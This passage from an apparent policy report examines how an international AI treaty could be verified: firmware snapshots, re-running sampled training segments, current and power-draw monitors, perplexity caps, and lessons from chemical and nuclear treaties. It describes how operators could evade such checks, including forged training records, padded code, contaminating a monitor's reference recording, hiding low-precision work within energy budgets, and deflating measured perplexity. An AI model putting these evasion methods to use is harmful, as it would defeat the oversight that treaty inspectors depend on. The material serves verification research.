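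### Shavit's design of 2023

An early design for this kind of accounting came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind had announced the year before). It had three parts:

1. Firmware, the control software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve later.
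2. Developers would keep a transcript of each training run, with enough detail to prove how it had produced those weights.
3. Governments would track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

Inspectors would pick chips at random, retrieve the snapshots and ask for the transcript behind each snapshot. They would then re-run sampled segments of the training on a trusted cluster. A snapshot without a matching transcript would point to undeclared training.

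Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. If a forbidden run left snapshots on 1 percent of the chips, inspecting 300 chips at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one snapshot. The number of inspections needed is almost the same for a stock of 100,000 chips as for ten million.

The design fails if the operator can tamper with the firmware. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that could report their location and how much computing they had done. They consider robust protection against tampering, which a state might attempt, essential and still in need of research.

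Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are doubtful about today's chips. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws once a chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### What inspectors would have to establish

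Baker and colleagues cover training, inference and other work on AI chips, and much of their scheme relies on equipment outside the chips. They start from the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete, and divide the task into four parts. The nuclear comparisons in the last column are approximate.

| Inspectors must establish that | An operator could cheat by | Nuclear comparison |
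|---|---|---|
| The declared work really ran | Forging the record of a training run | Measuring what is in a labelled cylinder |
| The declared work follows the rules | Declaring forbidden data and hoping nobody notices | Checking enrichment against a limit |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | Running extra jobs between the declared ones | The material balance |
| No large group of chips is missing from the declarations | Building a secret data centre | Searching for undeclared plants |

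A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Inspectors could find perfect accounts at every known site and still miss a secret site. Baker and colleagues therefore propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings, because few companies make the chips and many small sites could train a model together.

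Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues judge that an operator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

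The human layers could start sooner. A large AI project involves hundreds of people, many of whom would know if a declaration was false. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. If every visit lasted equally long, the employer could not tell who had reported something. The method would still fail if the few people who knew about a violation were all loyal.

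### Re-running a sample

To check that declared training really took place, Baker and colleagues build on Shavit's idea of repeating parts of it. In outline, the check would go like this:

1. The operator keeps the code, the data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.
2. Inspectors choose neighbouring pairs of checkpoints at random.
3. The operator loads the material onto a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and runs the chips. The operator controls what leaves the room, so that little more than a pass or a fail gets out.
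4. Inspectors run the declared code from the earlier checkpoint and compare the result with the later one.
5. They apply further tests to see whether the operator could have forged the record.
6. They add up the computing that the verified work needed and compare it with the site's total.

Inspectors would check a chatbot service by re-running a random sample of its requests, and a weather simulation by repeating the calculation between two saved states. The method therefore covers civilian work unrelated to AI, although each kind of program may need its own procedure.

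Sampling works well against widespread forgery. If an operator divided a run into 1,000 segments and forged 50, checking 60 at random would catch at least one forgery about 95 percent of the time and take roughly 6 percent of the original computing. Sampling works badly when an operator joins the records of two genuine runs, because only the segment at the join is false and the same 60 checks would have a 6 percent chance of including it. Inspectors would therefore also run tests that take little computing on every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights.

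Other tests make it harder to invent a record. The rules could require random starting weights and a random order of data, so that a forger could not choose them to produce the desired result. Models also tend to memorize the examples they have just trained on, and inspectors could test each checkpoint for this. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which combination of tests would rule out every forgery.

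An operator might also exaggerate how much computing its genuine work needed, by declaring the same job twice or submitting code with calculations that its chips never performed. Either trick would disguise hidden work as declared work, leaving less computing unexplained. Inspectors can look for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be harder to find.

Re-execution would help detect reinforcement learning at sites that only generate answers, where a power meter is no use. The answers depend on the exact weights, so inspectors who re-ran a sample would notice if the operator had declared the wrong ones. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use, so an operator that declared new weights every twenty minutes would have to explain where they came from. A forged history would be harder to rule out,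 however, because the model generates its own training data during the run and nobody can shuffle that data in advance.

### Why the same program can give a different answer

An honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because chips round numbers and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 leaves the total at 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add huge quantities of numbers, often in an order that varies from run to run.

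Inspectors could allow for small differences, but a cheater might then keep violations within that allowance. For inference, operators could avoid most of the problem by using whole-number arithmetic, making any deliberate randomness repeatable and re-running requests in their original batches. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition of inference is feasible. For training, they cite experiments in which the variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that inspectors could always tell the two apart.

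### Secrets and purpose

Inspectors can re-run the original requests only if somebody stores them, and they may contain medical records or classified intelligence. Operators could store them for only a few days, keep a small random sample, or leave large customers to store their own. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model, so the obstacle is confidentiality rather than money. The Pentagon withholds its requests to Claude even from Anthropic, and would be far more reluctant to load them onto a cluster that a foreign government helped to guard.

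If states did agree to this, inspectors could learn more about purpose than from a power meter. An automatic test on the trusted cluster could show whether an image-reading model had trained on images of crops or tanks. The test would help less with a general model such as Claude.

The scheme also leaves out small jobs by design. Baker and colleagues address work that uses thousands of chips for months, so a monthly balance would miss anything as small as GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 attack on a simulated network.

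### Recognising declared work by its current

Re-running a sample checks the work that operators declare, but inspectors also need to know whether the chips did anything else. Baker and colleagues suggest recording each declared job's pattern of power use or data traffic, then looking for chip-hours that do not fit those patterns. In November 2026 Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of this idea with a sensor outside the chip.

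Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Unlike the detectors that recognise training, a program called an isolation forest learned only from recordings of this permitted work. It repeatedly splits the recordings at random and gives a high score to any that take few splits to separate from the rest, because those are the most unusual.

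The program scored five seconds of current at a time and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores exceeded a threshold, which Kimpson set using separate recordings of declared work. On the main test day, short bursts of training alternated with declared inference. Excluding four that the recording cut short, there were 188 bursts, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. In separate recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training under each of five kinds of disguise.

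The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. In just under half an hour of answer generation, it raised no alarms, compared with three from Kimpson's training detector, but the monitor's long-run rate could still be as high as six an hour. The test day included no prompt reading.

An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, not necessarily training. When Kimpson ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, as the rules of such a system require. Its scores for those programs overlapped with its scores for hidden training, so inspectors could not use them to guess what the chip had been doing.

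### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor depends on its reference, the recordings of declared work that inspectors make at the start. If the recordings leave out something the operator regularly does, the alarm goes off whenever the operator does it. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor had learned only answer generation, and its alarm was on almost the whole time the chip was idle. That monitor was useless, but its fault was easy to notice.

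A reference that contains forbidden work is more dangerous. The program learns what normal work looks like from the recordings, which also determine how unusual a signal must be to set off the alarm. If an operator trains a model while inspectors are recording, the program may learn to accept training as normal, or the threshold may rise until training falls below it. The monitor then fails to detect hidden training, even though it behaves just as a good monitor would during declared work, raising no alarm.

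Inspectors therefore have to control the recording session so that the operator cannot train during it. They also need several sessions, because the signal drifts. In a rough check, a short reference from one day flagged 29 percent of ordinary answer generation on other days. Afterwards, inspectors can test the alarm by running some training themselves. Kimpson found that an easy test can mislead them, because a damaged monitor may catch plain training but miss training that runs alongside inference. The test therefore has to resemble what a cheat would do.

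This is a known problem in nuclear disarmament, where some schemes compare a warhead with a template, a measured example of a genuine warhead. Someone first has to establish that the template is genuine.

Kimpson used one chip and one small model with 168 million weights. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor, and they did not include the one that most reduced detection in the earlier studies. A commercial data centre would have many more kinds of work to declare, and each would need a recording. A broader range of normal signals may also make it easier for a cheat to imitate one.

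### How much work a power meter could miss

Inspectors might ignore the patterns and use power draw to estimate how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues used measurements of Nvidia A100s to calculate how much hidden work could escape such a check.

Counting operations from electricity use is difficult because some operations use more energy than others. Multiplying zeros uses less than multiplying varied numbers, because fewer transistors switch. Chips can also use numbers with 8 binary digits instead of 16, which saves energy and doubles an A100's peak speed.

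For 16-bit work, the measured cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. If an operator declares a trillion operations, inspectors have to accept an energy use of up to 2.19 joules. An operator who chose the cheapest numbers would need only 1.10 joules and could spend the rest on hidden 8-bit work at 0.51 picojoules per operation:

*(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1 trillion hidden operations*

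Uncertainty about the power a chip draws when it is not calculating adds some more. But hidden work also needs time on the chip. The worst case for inspectors comes when declared work takes 42 percent of the chip's capacity, which leaves 58 percent of the time for 8-bit work at twice the speed:

*0.58 × 2 = 1.16*

The hidden work could therefore reach 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the declared 16-bit format. The limit falls if inspectors know more, or can assume more about the cheat. The conditions in each row below include those in the rows above it, except for the 0.66 row, which is a separate case.

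| What inspectors know or assume | Most hidden work, as a multiple of declared-format capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The same, and hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers | 0.66 |
| They re-run the declared work and know the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the model layers in the experiments | 0.071 |
| The chip already has work loaded, so its background power cannot be as low as a cold chip's | 0.059 |

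These are upper limits that a real cheat might not reach, because they assume every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a real chip, and hid up to 0.41 of its capacity by matching honest runs with runs that did extra work but used the same total energy. The true worst case for a meter and a known number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even at 0.41, power alone is a poor basis for a compute limit.

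Inspectors cannot yet meet the conditions that the low figures depend on. Chips use more energy per operation at higher voltages, which go with higher clock speeds, and outsiders have no deployable way to confirm the clock speed. Without that confirmation, the ceiling is still about 1 even if inspectors re-run the declared work. The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what the cheat is computing, which inspectors cannot check directly. The measurements also came from the internal energy counter of one chip model, whereas a treaty would need an external meter. Kimpson and colleagues used only total energy, and expect that inspectors could learn more from how the power changes over time.

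### An example with 100,000 chips

Suppose a site has 100,000 A100s, each with a theoretical peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Over 30 days its capacity is:

*100,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations*

Suppose the operator wants to hide 10²⁶ operations. A US executive order once required developers to report training runs above that level.

| Ceiling | Hidden operations in 30 days, at most | Time to hide 10²⁶, at least |
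|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | About one month |
| 0.059 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | About 21 months |

The hidden amounts are upper limits based on theoretical capacity. Real training would take longer because it commonly achieves about half the peak rate. The one-month figure also assumes 8-bit numbers, and with 16-bit numbers the minimum is nearly two months. The example multiplies the result for one chip by 100,000, but Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole site, where the operator could also choose how to spread the work among chips.

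At a site with 100,000 chips, even the best figure, six percent, leaves unexplained as much computing as 6,000 chips can do. As at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, where annual accounts are too imprecise to rely on alone, inspectors would need other checks, such as traffic monitors, clock readings or frequent re-runs.

### What to do about an unexplained remainder

Baker and colleagues list responses in order of severity. Inspectors would first ask the operator for an explanation. If that did not settle the matter, they could re-run more of the work, interview more people or examine one part of the site closely. Next they could ask to see material that the rules normally protect, such as the operator's code. In an extreme case they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation, and governments could impose partial penalties before anyone had proved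 a violation.

Each step takes an honest operator time and makes it reveal some of its secrets, which gives it a reason to keep good records. The IAEA takes similar steps when a plant's records do not match its stock, and may require a full recount. But a treaty would have to set the consequences of an operator's refusal in advance. Without a rule like the one under which the IAEA's Board reported North Korea, an operator could leave the remainder unexplained indefinitely.

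Detection speed matters more for compute than for uranium. Diverted uranium enriched to 5 percent needs further enrichment before anyone can use it in a weapon, which gives governments some time to respond. A model is ready to use when its training ends, and the operator can copy it to another country within minutes. A monthly balance might correctly show that 200,000 chip-hours were missing, but only after the operator had copied the resulting model elsewhere.

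## Where a treaty could draw the line: chemicals, compute and capability

Inspectors who can account for a site's computing still need a rule defining which computing is forbidden. When they cannot tell from a technology itself how it is being used, a treaty can limit what people intend to do with it, how much of it they have, where they keep it or how powerful it becomes. Treaties usually combine several of these limits.

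| The rule limits | Example | What inspectors check | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared chemicals, plants and records | Ordinary chemicals used as weapons |
| Amount and kind of computing | Proposed ban on large training runs | FLOP used for training | Small runs that use better methods |
| Place | Proposed rule that large groups of chips stay at declared sites | Number and location of chips | Hidden chips, and forbidden work inside a declared site |
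| Capability | Proposed cap on how well a model predicts text | The model's test score | Gains from later stages of training |

### Purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. Phosgene, the deadliest gas of that war, is now used to make plastics and pesticides. A treaty that banned such substances outright would close much of the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

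Inspectors cannot see intent, so the negotiators added three lists, called schedules, and reporting rules for other chemicals.

| Group | Examples | Civilian use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Moderate | Declare plants above a set amount, for most chemicals one tonne a year |
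| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Very large | Declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Very large | Declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. If an ink factory declares that it used 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol, inspectors compare that figure with its purchases, stocks and sales, and check whether the plant could have made enough ink to use that much. They also look for equipment that an ink maker would not need, and can take samples to check for Schedule 1 chemicals. These checks test whether the amounts and equipment make sense for the declared business, without establishing what the managers intend.

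This has worked well for weapons that governments admitted having. Members destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under OPCW supervision, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

The system has failed against governments that lied. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian government aircraft had dropped chlorine on several towns, including Douma, where 43 people died in 2018. Chlorine is on none of the three lists, and Syria could legally own it to treat water. Using it against people made it a chemical weapon, but inspecting a water plant would not have revealed that intention. Syria also never fully accounted for its older programme. After its government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more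 than 100 undeclared sites.

The lists can also lag behind the weapons. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not yet on any list. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The purpose rule already covered Novichok, but members did not add it to Schedule 1 until 2019.

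Governments can also disagree about what counts as a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, which killed more than 120 hostages. Russia could call this law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. The convention's members did not decide until 2021 that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception.

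A member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that state's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. No member has demanded one in more than a quarter of a century. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

### The biological convention, without inspectors

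The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar purpose test. It bans microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no lists, no compulsory declarations and no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not disprove this until President Yeltsin admitted the leak in 1992.

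Talks on an inspection protocol began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to ordinary disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology made those disputes harder to resolve, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A weight limit would not help much, since a few microbes can multiply into a large stock within days.

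A purpose rule for AI would give governments grounds to condemn a forbidden use once evidence of it emerged, whichever model or chip was used. It would help inspectors much less in finding that use. Chemical inspectors have a list of molecules that have few peaceful uses and that an army needs by the tonne. A finished AI model is more like a microbe, because anyone with one copy can make more.

### Amount and kind: a ban on large training runs

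In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that avoids the question of purpose almost entirely. The Californian institute regards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. The draft is meant to prevent anyone from building it, whether for civilian or military reasons.

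| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The operator reports its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Operators could keep running existing models for customers. In the draft, unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption goes further than nuclear safeguards, which require the IAEA's Board to have evidence before it infers diversion.

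The ban would restrict training immediately. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word fragments takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below the best models of August 2025 because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that its members had to scrap dozens of warships.

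The limits are much looser for reinforcement learning. Take Olmo 3 32B Think, with its 32 billion weights. Pretraining and reinforcement learning took roughly:

*6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 6 × 10¹² ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

*6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.87 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP*

The pretraining would have broken the ban. The reinforcement learning, which raised test scores by several points, used about a third of the FLOP that would trigger the reporting requirement. Adding the FLOP spent on generating the answers would bring the total to just under half of that threshold, if the developers trained on every answer. A lower threshold would catch such runs, but also many harmless ones.

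Better methods also weaken a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with:

*10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP*

The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, while allowing work on applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But auditors would have to decide whether an idea for a better medical model also improves models in general, so they would again face the problem of judging what the work is for.

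Scher and colleagues left inference unrestricted partly because, they wrote, the models of 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They concede that a treaty must also control inference once running a model can cause catastrophic harm. The models that broke into the UK institute's simulated network in 2026 used only inference, so negotiators could no longer take the exemption for granted.

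### Place: declared sites and powered-off chips

Under the same draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a site that the treaty body monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to gather and list these groups, would update the list every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Companies would still own their chips, but a firm with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

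If a treaty allows large clusters only at declared sites, inspectors don't have to judge what an undeclared one is used for. It is a violation even if it is used only for civilian work such as weather forecasting. Cold War treaties contain similar rules. The START I treaty of 1991 barred countries from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused them with space rockets. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let American inspectors live outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk that made a permitted missile with a first stage much like that of a banned one. They could measure and X-ray large loads leaving the factory but could not go inside.

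Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because so few can do only limited training. At half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. They would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in a week and the threshold of 10²⁴, where the ban on new models starts, in two years. But the ban on further training of older models starts at 10²³, which they would reach in about 73 days. The draft is therefore weakest against someone who downloads a capable open model and improves it in secret.

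Hidden chips are harder to find in smaller groups. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

Once the chips are at a declared site, inspectors still have to work out what the chips are being used for. The draft allows cameras, power and network measurements, declarations and re-runs of declared work. If none of these gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, a plant normally keeps running while inspectors investigate. The shutdown rule would give operators a strong incentive to cooperate, but a government that depended on those chips for its hospitals or its army would resist it.

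The draft allows for less physical access by foreign inspectors, and more automated checks, at military and intelligence sites. Governments would probably never sign without this concession, but it means that inspectors would see least where military use is most likely, much as nuclear inspectors cannot follow uranium into a submarine.

### Capability: perplexity as a yardstick

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a number that might serve. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Developers could therefore compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

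*perplexity = (1 ÷ probability the model gave to the whole text)^(1 ÷ number of fragments)*

Suppose a text has three fragments, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The whole text then has a probability of 1/64, and the model's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model has a lower perplexity. Engineers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

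Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

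Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as a limit. He argued that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also argued that a company could easily game the measure, and that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

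OpenAI's own models support the complaint that perplexity misses some gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A cap set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Such a cap would matter more now, because pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3.

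Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, test scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did among the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies under a cap, a year's progress would take about 23 months:

*12 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 23*

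Ivanov warns that the delay could be shorter in practice, because companies under a cap would put more money into the kinds of training the cap did not cover.

Gaming the measure is easy because a cheat only has to make a model look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would spot that at once, but a cheat could be subtler. If a model gave one correct fragment in ten only a hundredth of the probability it otherwise would, the loss would rise by 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, and the perplexity by 58 percent. The knowledge would still be in the weights, and a little further training could restore the model's predictions. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors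 read the training code and data and do this further training themselves.

Even honest companies' scores would be hard to compare, because each company cuts text into fragments differently. If another company's software cut the same text into six fragments and its model also gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. The two models would have predicted the text equally well, but one score would be half the other. Inspectors could avoid this by using the number of characters in the calculation instead of the number of fragments. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare a shared test.

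They favour a cap despite its gaps, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. Their larger worry is that companies would keep finding better training methods while the cap held, so models could improve sharply soon after someone lifted or broke it. Anthropic raised a similar concern, according to Lorica.

Unlike a test of the finished model, a perplexity cap would let developers stop before crossing the line, because they measure loss throughout pretraining. But developers cannot tell from perplexity which abilities lie beyond the cap. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the graph. This makes perplexity a weaker marker than enrichment level. Physics explains why uranium enriched to 90 percent works in a bomb and uranium enriched to 4 percent does not, while the link between perplexity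 and any particular danger is only a pattern in past models.

### Is the nuclear model the wrong one?

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear arms control is a useful guide to any of these rules. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how states had verified three types of nuclear agreement and was fairly optimistic, concluding that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI could be reduced to levels that nuclear arms control had managed successfully. This conclusion covers only AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. The preparation would have to include secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could extend quickly when they had the will.

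The history of safeguards supports the advice to start early. The IAEA already had inspectors, laboratories and legal agreements when Iraq's hidden programme came to light, and it still needed years to close the gaps. But the methods for checking chips are not ready, as Baker and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 study. "Successfully managed" is also a modest standard, since nuclear verification did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

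The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison for three reasons. AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. A country gains enormously from its first nuclear weapon, even a crude one, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

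AI's wide range of uses is a good argument against inspecting all AI, but a weaker argument against a rule that covers only a few hundred very large sites.

The commentary makes nuclear material sound scarcer than it is when it discusses withholding ingredients. Many countries have natural uranium but lack enrichment plants, which other countries have refused to sell them. Chip factories are at least as rare. One Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, according to Scher and colleagues. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that smugglers already get chips into China and that Chinese firms will eventually make their own. Better algorithms are a more serious problem for any attempt to withhold chips, because the computation needed for a given AI model may fall to a third every year, while the uranium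 needed for a bomb does not.

The point about gradual value is correct, but it partly supports a treaty. States have often limited things that differ only by degree, such as the tonnage of warships or, in a 1974 treaty, the size of underground nuclear tests. If a slightly better model brings only a slight advantage, inspectors can miss small violations without much harm. Even a small missed violation could do serious harm if superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting lead, a possibility described in the commentary as unproven.

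The commentary recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead of an "IAEA for AI". Such bodies could improve the safety of medical or banking software, where companies and governments mostly want the same thing. They would do little to reassure a government that suspects a rival of secretly training a military model, because a state might gain from hiding a weapons programme, while airlines do not gain from hiding unsafe aircraft.

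### When better monitoring means better spying

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley uses the episode to argue that instruments cannot determine how much uncertainty governments should accept.

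Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but do not cap them. A more capable monitor can leave less room for such an agreement, because one that can confirm the declarations may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are and which sites do military work. Better analysis increases this risk, since a rival can store the data now and study it later with more advanced AI. The inspected state therefore releases less data. The other side becomes less certain and, under pressure from treaty opponents at home, asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

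Each step is plausible, and OpenAI's experience with perplexity shows how the spiral could begin. Pachocki writes that the company hesitated to publish even this one series of numbers because it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. But OpenAI did publish, and Anthropic followed twelve days later, because both companies valued a shared measure more than keeping that information secret. The spiral is a risk, but governments can stop it if they want an agreement enough. The INF Treaty brought foreign inspectors to missile bases 24 years after the quarrel over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

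Inspections could also reveal less. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. Similarly, the OPCW's portable instruments can run in a mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and hides everything else, so a factory can protect its recipes. This works because chemists know what the forbidden molecules look like. Nobody has an equivalent library of forbidden computations, and Daley admits it is still conjecture that filtering could hold up against a determined state.

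Daley also proposes that American and Chinese experts jointly test monitors, including by trying to fool them, before their governments take fixed positions. Seismologists from many countries did this for two decades before the comprehensive test ban of 1996, but AI researchers would have much less time.

### Making military AI easier to recognise

Governments could also change the technology, or how armies use it, so that outsiders can tell the uses apart. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) looks for ways to do this at four points: a model's inputs (data, algorithms and chips), its abilities, the products built on it, and the way people deploy them. Chips look like the most promising input, but the same chips can model the climate or a military campaign. General models make the uses even harder to tell apart, because a model that triages hospital patients could also triage battlefield casualties.

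One remedy would be to build separate models for military work. This already happens to some extent in drones, which need fast reactions from a small chip on board and so use different models from office assistants. It is much less likely for planning, research and intelligence analysis, where a general model does well. The Pentagon's use of Claude has made Hickey's 2024 assessment out of date. Hickey had judged that improvements in civilian models were bringing few military gains, because the models were too unreliable for most military settings.

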